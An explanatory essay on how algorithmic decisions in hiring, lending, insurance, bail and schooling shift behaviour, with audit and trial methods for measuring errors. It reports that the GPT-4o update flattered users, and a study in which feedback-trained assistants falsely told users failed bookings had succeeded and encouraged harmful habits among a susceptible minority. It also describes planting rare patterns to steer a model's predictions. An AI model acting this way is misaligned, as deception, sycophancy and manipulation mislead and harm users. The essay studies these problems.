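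Across the market, the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back fell by 52%, and it fell more among experienced employers. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them. These results compare the market before and after the website launched its tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the tool may not have caused the whole fall.

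Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs on the site. The correlation between reputation and hearing back rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but a newcomer can't earn one until somebody hires her. A rejected borrower has a similar problem, because she never gets to show that she would repay.

It is less clear whether employers now hire worse people. Galdin and Silbert used an economic model to simulate an extreme case in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues instead looked at what happened after the launch and found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs. The two findings are compatible, because total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs.

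Other studies suggest that the effect depends on what employers read and know. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved applicants' letters, especially the weak ones, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can also make skill easier to see under some conditions. This could happen if able workers benefit more from the tools than others. On Freelancer.com, better writers spent longer editing the AI's drafts, and those who edited longer were more likely to get a job offer.

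### Appeals written by AI

Patients are using AI against insurers too. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it as a way to fight back against companies that use AI to deny care. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) explains that if a California regulator has overturned an insurer's demand for an X-ray before an MRI scan, a model can reuse the regulator's reasoning in another patient's appeal letter.

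Making appeal letters easier to write should raise the appeal rate, particularly among patients who give up because they don't know what to file, but it is hard to say by how much. Unell cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age Americans with private insurance, in which 21% said that they or a relative had had a denial in the past year, and about half of those had appealed. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first comes from denials that families with a different kind of insurance remembered, while the second covers every denied request. Neither separates appeals written with AI from the rest.

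When more patients appeal, the overturn rate can fall even if the insurer's denials stay the same. Out of 1,000 denials at the 2024 rates, patients appeal 115 and win about 93. Suppose AI tools raise the number of appeals to 400, and 60% of the extra ones succeed. Patients then get 264 denials reversed instead of 93, but the overturn rate falls from 81% to 66%. An insurer could present that drop as proof that its denials have become more accurate. The extra appeals would also narrow the possible range for the share of denials that are reversible, from 9–98% to 26–86%.

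Insurers' reviewers might learn to give less weight to well-written letters, as employers did. But an appeal usually also rests on test results and treatment records, which a language model can organise but can't improve without falsifying them. If a denial was wrong because nobody had pointed to the right page of the file, an AI-written letter that does so makes the decision better. AI may therefore do less damage to appeals than to cover letters, unless insurers receive so many appeals that they stop reading them carefully.

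### Acting together

So far, each person has taken the rule as given and changed only her own behaviour. People who coordinate can change the data a firm learns from, and so change the rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss this as *algorithmic collective action* and connect it to the power firms have over the people they make predictions about.

Suppose a lender trains its model on 100,000 past loans, of which 10% ended in default. About one borrower in a thousand asks for an amount ending in 37, such as $5,037. Now 500 borrowers who are sure to repay agree to ask for such amounts. The next training set contains about 600 of these loans, only about 10 of which defaulted. A model flexible enough to fit the pattern will estimate a default risk of under 2% for anyone who asks for an amount ending in 37, including friends of the group whom the lender would otherwise refuse. The group succeeded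 with only 0.5% of the borrowers because hardly anyone else asked for such amounts. If it had chosen amounts ending in 00, which thousands of other borrowers request, it would have changed the estimate much less.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) experimented with a language model that classified freelancers' résumés, and found that very small groups could control its predictions by planting a rare pattern in their text.

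A group of borrowers would have a harder time, because it needs members who already get loans and reliably repay them, and those members gain nothing for themselves. If the friends who use the signal then default, the pattern weakens at the next retraining. The lender can also remove the signal by rounding the amounts. A fraud ring could use the same method as a group of unfairly rejected borrowers.

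Patients can act together by appealing, without needing a hidden signal. In the earlier example of an insurer that denies people who rarely appeal, half of the denials in group B were wrong, but only 5% of the wrongly denied people appealed. If about 29% of them did, making 143 appeals instead of 25, denying that group would stop being profitable. One patient with an AI-written letter can win her own case without affecting the insurer's policy, but a charity that used the same software to file appeals for the whole group could make the policy unprofitable.

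## What if the policy influences the people who review it?

Appeals and human review are independent checks on a model only if its output doesn't sway the reviewers. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 200 of them wrongly, and a second reviewer rereads each denial and never reverses a correct one. Reviewers who haven't seen the model's recommendation catch 60% of the wrong denials, so they reverse 120. Reviewers who see it first catch only 30% and reverse 60.

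The share of denials reversed falls from 12% to 6%, just as it would if the insurer had halved its wrong denials. But the insurer still makes 200 wrong denials, and the number that stand rises from 80 to 140. If the insurer retrains the policy on the reviewers' verdicts, all 140 will count as correct.

Adding a reviewer helps only if they catch mistakes the others miss. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If seeing the policy's recommendation lowers each reviewer's catch rate to 30%, but they still err independently, they miss 49%. If it also leads them to overlook exactly the same errors, they miss 70%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Medicare's WISeR pilot requires a clinician to review every denial, but that rule doesn't determine which of these cases applies.

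*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It resembles *anchoring*, in which a person's later judgement shifts towards the first number or opinion they see. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced one of the largest effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

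Correct suggestions may have helped, so the gap in results between correct and wrong suggestions may overstate the harm done by the wrong ones. The researchers also invented the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product would mislead anyone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, both before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 560 assisted assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Harmful switches occurred in about 7% of assessments, but the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, though it appeared to make the resulting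 errors larger.

How much reviewers over-rely on automated advice depends heavily on who they are and what the task is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work like their own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that 3.9% of cadets followed incorrect AI advice, versus 9.0% of the public. The cadets didn't have a similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

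Small differences in effort can also affect how often people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. An insurer could easily create the same imbalance, for example by letting a physician accept a denial with one click but asking for a written explanation to overturn it.

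### When advice helps, and when people ignore it

Hiding the recommendation would also take away good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made their decisions worse than they were with no support. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased lists removed much of the benefit.

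Sometimes people make little use of advice that would help them. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, half of 50 physicians had access to a language model. Their median diagnostic reasoning score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

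An experiment with lenders and recruiters found that AI advice can shift the overall pattern of decisions even when people often don't follow it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

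The professionals followed the two models equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice changed who got chosen. The professionals favoured women without AI, showed no preference between men and women with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. So a bank can't assume its loan officers are independent just because they often override the software.

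### Judges who saw a risk score

The best evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number was even, which made the assignment effectively random.

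The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. In each group, the judge released 705 people without cash bail, which was 74.8% of the group without the assessment and 74.4% of the group with it. On that measure, the assessment seemed to make no difference.

The assessment did affect individual decisions, however. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the assessment and 75.5% with it. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52% when the formula recommended bail, and lowered it from 15% to 11% when the formula recommended release. Because these changes nearly offset each other, the overall release rate barely changed.

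Greater agreement didn't mean greater accuracy. An error means releasing someone who then commits a crime, or requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but random assignment allows a comparison between the groups. About the same share of each group would have committed no crime if released, so the group in which the judge released more of these people must contain fewer needless bail decisions.

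When the judge saw the assessment, 53.1% of cases ended in release with no new crime and 21.3% in release followed by a new crime. Without it, the shares were 52.4% and 22.4%. Errors were about 1.7 percentage points less common with the assessment, with 0.7 points fewer needless bail decisions and 1.1 points fewer releases followed by a new crime (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). By a rough calculation from these figures, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The trial found no clear improvement, but it could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

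If the county had rated the formula by how often the judge agreed with it, showing the judge its recommendations would alone have raised its score by 5.6 points. On its own, the formula tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in agreement in a larger trial in Utah. Judges in four counties decided 9,855 cases from paper files, without a hearing.

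| Trial | Agreed with the recommendation, assessment hidden | Agreed, assessment shown | Released without cash bail, assessment hidden | Released, assessment shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 69.9% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Utah's judges were much stricter than the formula, so moving towards it meant releasing more people. They still ignored it in most of the cases where it recommended release. The table shows that the assessment influenced the judges, but not whether the additional releases were good decisions.

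In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges. They find no sign of over-reliance, and in one study judges' use of the recommendations declined over time. These findings may not apply to an insurer's reviewers, because a judge doesn't work for the organisation that built the score and usually hears from lawyers on both sides.

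### A target based on the model's prediction

The *Class Action Complaint* in the nH Predict lawsuit alleges that managers punished employees who departed from the model's predictions, and that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length. The complaint cites a STAT investigation for both claims, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

For their investigation, Ross and Herman (2023) obtained internal documents from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that set a target of 3% for 2022 and less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, a detail the complaint's wording leaves out. If the model predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days. A case manager could therefore give one patient five extra days only if the others left at least four days early in total.

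Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was one of several measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care.

Case managers gather the records and recommend whether to continue care, and a physician makes the final decision. Ross and Herman report that in 2021 staff complained about physicians ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

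A target like this can make the model look accurate. Suppose a patient needs 25 days of care, the model predicts 17, and the case manager arranges for her to leave on day 17. The record then shows a perfect prediction. If the company retrained the model on such stays, it would learn to predict 17 days for similar patients. The gap between predicted and actual stays would mostly measure how well staff had met the target.

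The former employees said they had disagreed with the predictions, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense. Training reviewers to be more sceptical wouldn't help if they already doubt the model but fear losing their jobs.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Companies that make language-model assistants, such as ChatGPT, can tune them on users' ratings of the replies. Users rate a reply after reading it, so a reply can win approval by flattering the user or agreeing with a mistaken belief. Researchers call this behavior *sycophancy*.

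OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI trains such models by rating their replies with several reward signals and making highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

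Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one. The results were good, and so were most of its other tests. The model's behaviour seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

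The user trial failed because of what it measured. Comparing two versions on different users can show which one gets better ratings, but it will also favour a version that gets them by flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy.

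Even a slight preference for agreement among users can make a model increasingly agreeable through training. Suppose 30% of a model's replies to people with a false belief endorse that belief. Users compare pairs of replies, and when only one reply agrees with them, they choose it 60% of the time. If the company trains the model to imitate the chosen replies, the share that endorse the belief rises to 34%. After five such rounds it is 53%, although the users' preference hasn't changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general mathematical account of how training on people's preferences can have this effect.

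### Simulated users who were easy to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when such training continues for several rounds. The researchers used a small language model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the first model's replies. The researchers then trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

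In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the assistant poorly when it reported the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful habits, such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage those habits.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to tell the two groups apart from their descriptions and encouraged the harmful behaviour mainly among the susceptible users, which earned it the highest ratings. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before training, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered this encouragement.

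Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and began discouraging people from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

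These results show that a model trained on ratings can learn to manipulate a small minority, but not how often this happens with real people. The model saw descriptions that revealed the simulated users' character, although the effect persisted when no one was described as gullible. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

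Companies have since reported milder versions of the problem in systems trained on real feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant trained partly to attract "Love" reactions. Users had often given these to friendly farewells, and the assistant began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!". The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with aggressive training.

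*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a commercial chatbot, found that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question but gave one after the final answer, so the predicted ratings favoured long answers over questions. The developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate replies.

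Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that training can still increase agreement with the user when the judge's instructions describe supportiveness in terms of validation or avoiding conflict.

### How far the comparison with loans and care goes

A lender or insurer that tunes its policy on reviewers' agreement makes the same mistake as a company that tunes a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Both treat a person's approval as evidence of quality after their own system has influenced that person. The simulation in which 2% of users were susceptible resembles the earlier example of the insurer that learned to deny people who rarely appeal. In both, tuning concentrates the harm on people whose feedback doesn't reveal it.

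But patients don't enjoy being refused care the way users tend to enjoy flattery, so they have a reason to contest a wrong denial even if they lack the means. The approval that shapes an insurer's policy usually comes from reviewers, who don't suffer the consequences of a mistake. Tuning on their agreement would therefore favour decisions they find easy to accept, which might be stricter or more lenient than patients would want.

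A chatbot also has far more ways to influence its reviewer than a risk score does, because it can change every word of a reply to suit the reader, while a risk score is only a number. Lenders eventually see whether a borrower repays, an outcome that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Insurers often have no comparable evidence of whether a refused treatment was necessary, so prior authorization is closer to the chatbot case than lending is.

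An insurer might use a language model to write the reasons for each proposed denial, and tune the model on how often physicians sign the denials. This training would reward reasons that persuade a busy physician, whether or not they fit the patient. Checking the reasons for false statements might not be enough, because the model could learn to leave out facts that favour approval.

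## How can a policy's errors and effects be measured?

Reviewers who have seen a model's recommendation can't provide independent evidence about it, and appeals cover only the denials that someone contests, so an insurer that wants better evidence has to collect it deliberately. It might want to know how many of its decisions were wrong by its stated criteria, or how the policy affected people compared with some other policy. These are different questions, because an insurer could correctly apply a rule requiring six weeks of physiotherapy before a back scan in every case and still leave its patients worse off than they would be with no rule.

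### Auditing a random sample

A *random audit* measures the policy's errors. The insurer draws a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and independent reviewers decide each case again.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials in a year. Patients appeal 11,500 of them, and the insurer reverses 9,280. Without an audit, the reversible share of all denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Reviewers then examine a random 1,000 of the 88,500 unappealed denials and find that 300 were wrong. Each sampled denial stands for 88.5 unappealed ones, so an estimated 26,550 unappealed denials were wrong. Adding the 9,280 reversals gives 35,830, or 35.8% of all denials.

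The margin of error for the unappealed denials, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 2.8 percentage points

Unappealed denials are 88.5% of the total, so the margin for all denials is about 2.5 points. A thousand reviews have narrowed the range from 88 points to about five. Halving the margin would take 4,000 reviews in total.

The estimate counts every reversal as a mistake and every upheld denial as correct. If all 2,220 upheld denials were wrong, it would rise to 38.1%. If half of the reversals happened only because a doctor sent in a missing document, the estimate would fall to 31.2%. The insurer can replace both assumptions with evidence by also auditing a few hundred appealed cases.

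Reviewers should not see the model's score, the original decision or the reasons for it. The insurer can mix approved requests in with the denied ones so that reviewers can't assume a request was denied. Reviewing approved requests also lets the insurer estimate how many were wrongly approved. Without that estimate, a policy that approved everything would appear to make no errors, because it would have no wrong denials.

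Even blind reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 20% of wrong denials and fault 5% of correct ones, then when a share *p* of denials is wrong, they will report a share of 0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the observed 30% gives a true share of 33.3%. False alarms distort the estimate more when errors are rare. If only 2% of denials were wrong, the same reviewers would report 6.5%.

A model can make the audit more precise without replacing it. For example, a model trained on earlier audits might label 26% of all 88,500 unappealed denials as wrong. If it labels 24% of the 1,000 audited cases as wrong and the reviewers found 30%, its rate is six points too low, and adding those points to 26% gives a corrected estimate of 32%. If the model's labels differ from the reviewers' on only 100 of the 1,000 cases, the margin of error falls from 2.8 points to 1.9. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered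 inference*, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends it to policies that change their own data.

### What an audit can't fix

Some criteria are too vague to audit. If a plan covers "reasonable" care, two careful reviewers may disagree about the same file. Suppose they agree that 225 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, but only one of them objects to another 150. The share of wrong denials is then between 22.5% and 37.5%, a wider range than the sampling error. A larger sample won't narrow this range, so the insurer needs clearer criteria.

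Clear criteria can also measure the wrong thing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It seemed to treat racial groups alike when judged against patients' later medical costs. But Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had more trouble getting care. When researchers judged the algorithm against more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities.

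An audit of decisions also misses patients whose doctors never sent a request. To count them, the insurer would have to start from a list of everyone with the relevant condition.

### Randomised rollouts and held-back groups

To learn what a policy does to people, an organisation needs to know what would have happened to them under another policy. In a *randomised rollout*, it introduces the new policy for a randomly chosen group first and compares that group with the people still under the old one. Random choice makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

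The organisation can also keep a small *held-back group* on the old policy after everyone else has moved to the new one. People may take months to adapt to a new rule, so early results may not last. If a recession arrives in the meantime, it affects both groups, so the comparison still works.

The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each policy. Say an insurer asks some clinics, chosen at random, for more paperwork. Each group of clinics has 1,000 patients who need a certain scan. Under the old policy, doctors request 800 scans and the insurer approves 720. Under the new one, they request 700 and it approves 665. The approval rate rises from 90% to 95%, but the share of patients who get a scan falls from 72% to 66.5%.

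Researchers can learn more by recording decisions as well as outcomes. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also describe a pilot that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool recommending a programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. If the researchers had tracked only employment, they could not have told whether the recommendations were bad or just unused.

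Randomised comparisons normally assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobseekers and 300 vacancies, and a job centre trains 500 of the jobseekers, chosen at random. The trained group gets 200 of the jobs and the others get 100, so training appears to raise the chance of finding work from 20% to 40%. But if there are still only 300 vacancies, the trainees took jobs that the others would have got, and training everyone would leave 30% with jobs, the same as training no one.

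In prior authorization, the spillover might occur through doctors. A doctor with patients under both policies may start writing every request to meet the stricter policy's requirements, which would make the policies look more alike than they are. Assigning whole clinics to one policy or the other, or whole towns in the job centre's case, keeps more of these effects inside one group. But there are fewer clinics than patients, so the margin of error grows.

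### Before and after

Without a randomised trial, researchers sometimes compare results before and after a policy began. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a study by Albright of a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail or give a reason for not doing so. Such releases jumped when the law took effect. White defendants gained more than Black defendants with the same risk level, by 30% among low-risk defendants and 62% among moderate-risk defendants.

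This design assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. A sudden jump on the day a law takes effect is fairly persuasive, but a slow decline over several years is much less so. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out that places often adopt risk scores along with other reforms, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the jail population.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A cut-off can act as a natural experiment. If a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600, applicants who score 599 and 601 are nearly alike, but only those with 601 get loans. A difference in their later finances is probably due to the loan. Researchers call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

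Comparing people just above and below a loan cut-off, such as a credit score of 600, assumes that their prospects would change smoothly across it if the lending decision didn't change there. This assumption fails if people can aim for the cut-off, because those at 601 may then include many who paid down debts to get there. It also fails if something else changes at the same score, for example if a landlord uses 600 too. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, so the effect of a loan at 600 is weak evidence of its effect at 450.

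*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012. The system used over 40 features to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors could use the labels to decide whom to help first.

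The predictions were good, with an AUC of 0.80. Among roughly 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would therefore have reached white pupils before others who were equally likely to graduate.

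The labels' effect on graduation is less clear. The system labelled a pupil high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 75.5%. The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of that cut-off, in districts that used the system. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimated effect of the moderate label, compared with the low one, was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

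So the label may have done nothing or helped a great deal. An effect of 4.8 points would be about as large as the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. Even with records on 215,000 pupils, the researchers couldn't tell whether the label helped, because fewer than 1% of the pupils were close enough to the cutoff.

The estimate also misses part of the system's possible effect, because it compares pupils with different labels, not schools with and without the system. If counsellors ignored the labels and worked from the scores, pupils on both sides of the line would benefit equally and the gap would be zero. A spillover could instead make the estimate too large. If a tutor gives their one free place to a pupil just below the line instead of one just above it, the gap includes both the first pupil's gain and the second's loss.

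Randomised trials haven't shown much benefit from such systems either, at least in the short run. In a US Department of Education trial with 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year in schools that had adopted an early-warning system, but suspensions and low grades didn't change.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They built one model from all the features and another from facts about schools and districts alone, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11% of pupils rated most at risk by each model, 61% graduated in the full model's group and 68% in the simpler model's group. If help raises anyone's chance of graduating by five points, helping either group should produce the same number of extra graduates. That assumption is the weak point, because the study had no evidence about which pupils respond best to help. The simpler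 model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. But the comparison shows that a more accurate prediction may do little good if the extra accuracy doesn't change how many people benefit.

### Weighting old decisions by their chances

An organisation that already makes some decisions at random, and records the probabilities, can use its records to learn about other policies. It can do this by reweighting, also called *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed. The audit used this method when it counted each sampled denial 88.5 times.

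Suppose, for example, that a lender has four loan applicants. It always approves Ann and approves one of Bob, Cara and Dan at random. Ann, Bob and Cara would repay, but Dan would default, so the true repayment rate is 75%. Ann counts once because she was certain to be approved, and whoever the lender picks from the other three counts three times because each had a one-in-three chance.

| Also approved | Repayment rate among borrowers | Weighted estimate for all four |
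|---|---|---|
| Bob | 100% | 100% |
| Cara | 100% | 100% |
| Dan | 50% | 25% |
| Average over the three draws | 83% | 75% |

The weighted estimate is right on average, while the simple rate is too high. But no single draw gives 75%, and the weighted estimate varies more between draws than the simple rate does. With thousands of applicants, this variation mostly averages out, unless some applicants have a tiny chance of approval. If the lender approves a certain kind of applicant 1% of the time, each one approved counts a hundred times, and a few lucky repayments can distort the result.

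To estimate how a new policy would have done, the organisation keeps only the cases in which the new policy agrees with the decision actually made:

estimated value = (1/n) × sum of (outcome / chance of the decision made), over the cases where the two policies agree

Here n counts all cases, including those dropped. Like all reweighting, this method fails if the old policy was a fixed cut-off, with no randomness in its decisions, or if the people deciding relied on information that isn't in the file.

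Spillovers and adaptation are problems here too. Weighting corrects for whom the old policy chose, but the records still describe people who were responding to that policy. If a lender announces a cut-off of 650 instead of 600, some applicants will change their behaviour in ways that earlier records cannot show.

Li, Li and colleagues propose measuring that response by running slight variations of the policy side by side. A lender could use a cut-off of 600 in most towns and 605 in a few, then compare applicants' debts and repayments to estimate the sensitivity that determines whether retraining converges. The method needs one variation for each adjustable number in the policy, so it suits policies with only a handful of them, and it shows only how people respond to small changes.

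They also calculate how chance errors build up when an organisation retrains repeatedly. An unlucky sample changes the model, which alters the next round's data. By their formula, the margin of error ends up about 2% wider than after a single round if each retraining passes on 20% of any deviation, as in the coin example, and about 2.3 times as wide if each passes on 90%.

### Algorithms that explore

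Exploration can be part of the policy. The simplest method, *epsilon-greedy*, decides a small share of cases at random and the rest by the current best guess. Another, the *upper confidence bound* method, ranks people by the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

The optimistic lender experiments with the applicants it knows least about. Suppose it wrongly believes that type B applicants repay 70% of the time, when it needs 80% to break even. If that belief rests on 14 repayments in 20 loans, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 90%, so the lender approves more of them and finds out that they repay well. If it rests on 1,400 repayments in 2,000 loans, the upper limit is 72% and the lender stops approving them.

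Weighting requires a known probability of approval for each person, which epsilon-greedy provides. The optimistic method collects data on neglected groups, but it always approves whoever ranks highest, so it provides no probabilities to use for weighting.

### Choosing whom to interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested the optimistic method on 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of interviews didn't lead to a hire.

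The researchers trained two algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017 and had each choose whom to interview from the later applicants. The standard algorithm picked people with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for applicants whose features were unusual in its training data. Both updated after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired | Black or Hispanic | Women |
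|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The exploring algorithm had no diversity target. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants largely because the company had interviewed few people like them. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

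The hiring rates in the algorithms' rows are estimates, because the algorithms never ran at the company and many of the people they chose were never interviewed. The researchers estimated each rate by reweighting the interviewed applicants whom the algorithm also chose, which assumes that recruiters weren't choosing on information missing from the data. The assumption is fairly plausible because recruiters saw little beyond the standardised application form. A comparison of lenient and strict recruiters also supports it, since the strict ones didn't pick better candidates.

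Missing outcomes also limited what the algorithms could learn. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm could learn only from those five. A live version would have learned faster and might have turned to other applicants sooner.

The results are good evidence that the recruiters were missing promising people, including many from groups they seldom interviewed, but weaker evidence that the benefits of exploration outweigh its drawbacks. The standard algorithm had the higher hiring rate during the 16-month test, as one might expect when there are already plenty of data to learn from. Li and colleagues found an advantage in learning when they simulated changes in applicants' quality over time. They also defined quality as receiving and accepting a job offer, so the measure includes any bias among the company's interviewers.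 Too few employees had performance ratings to check this properly.
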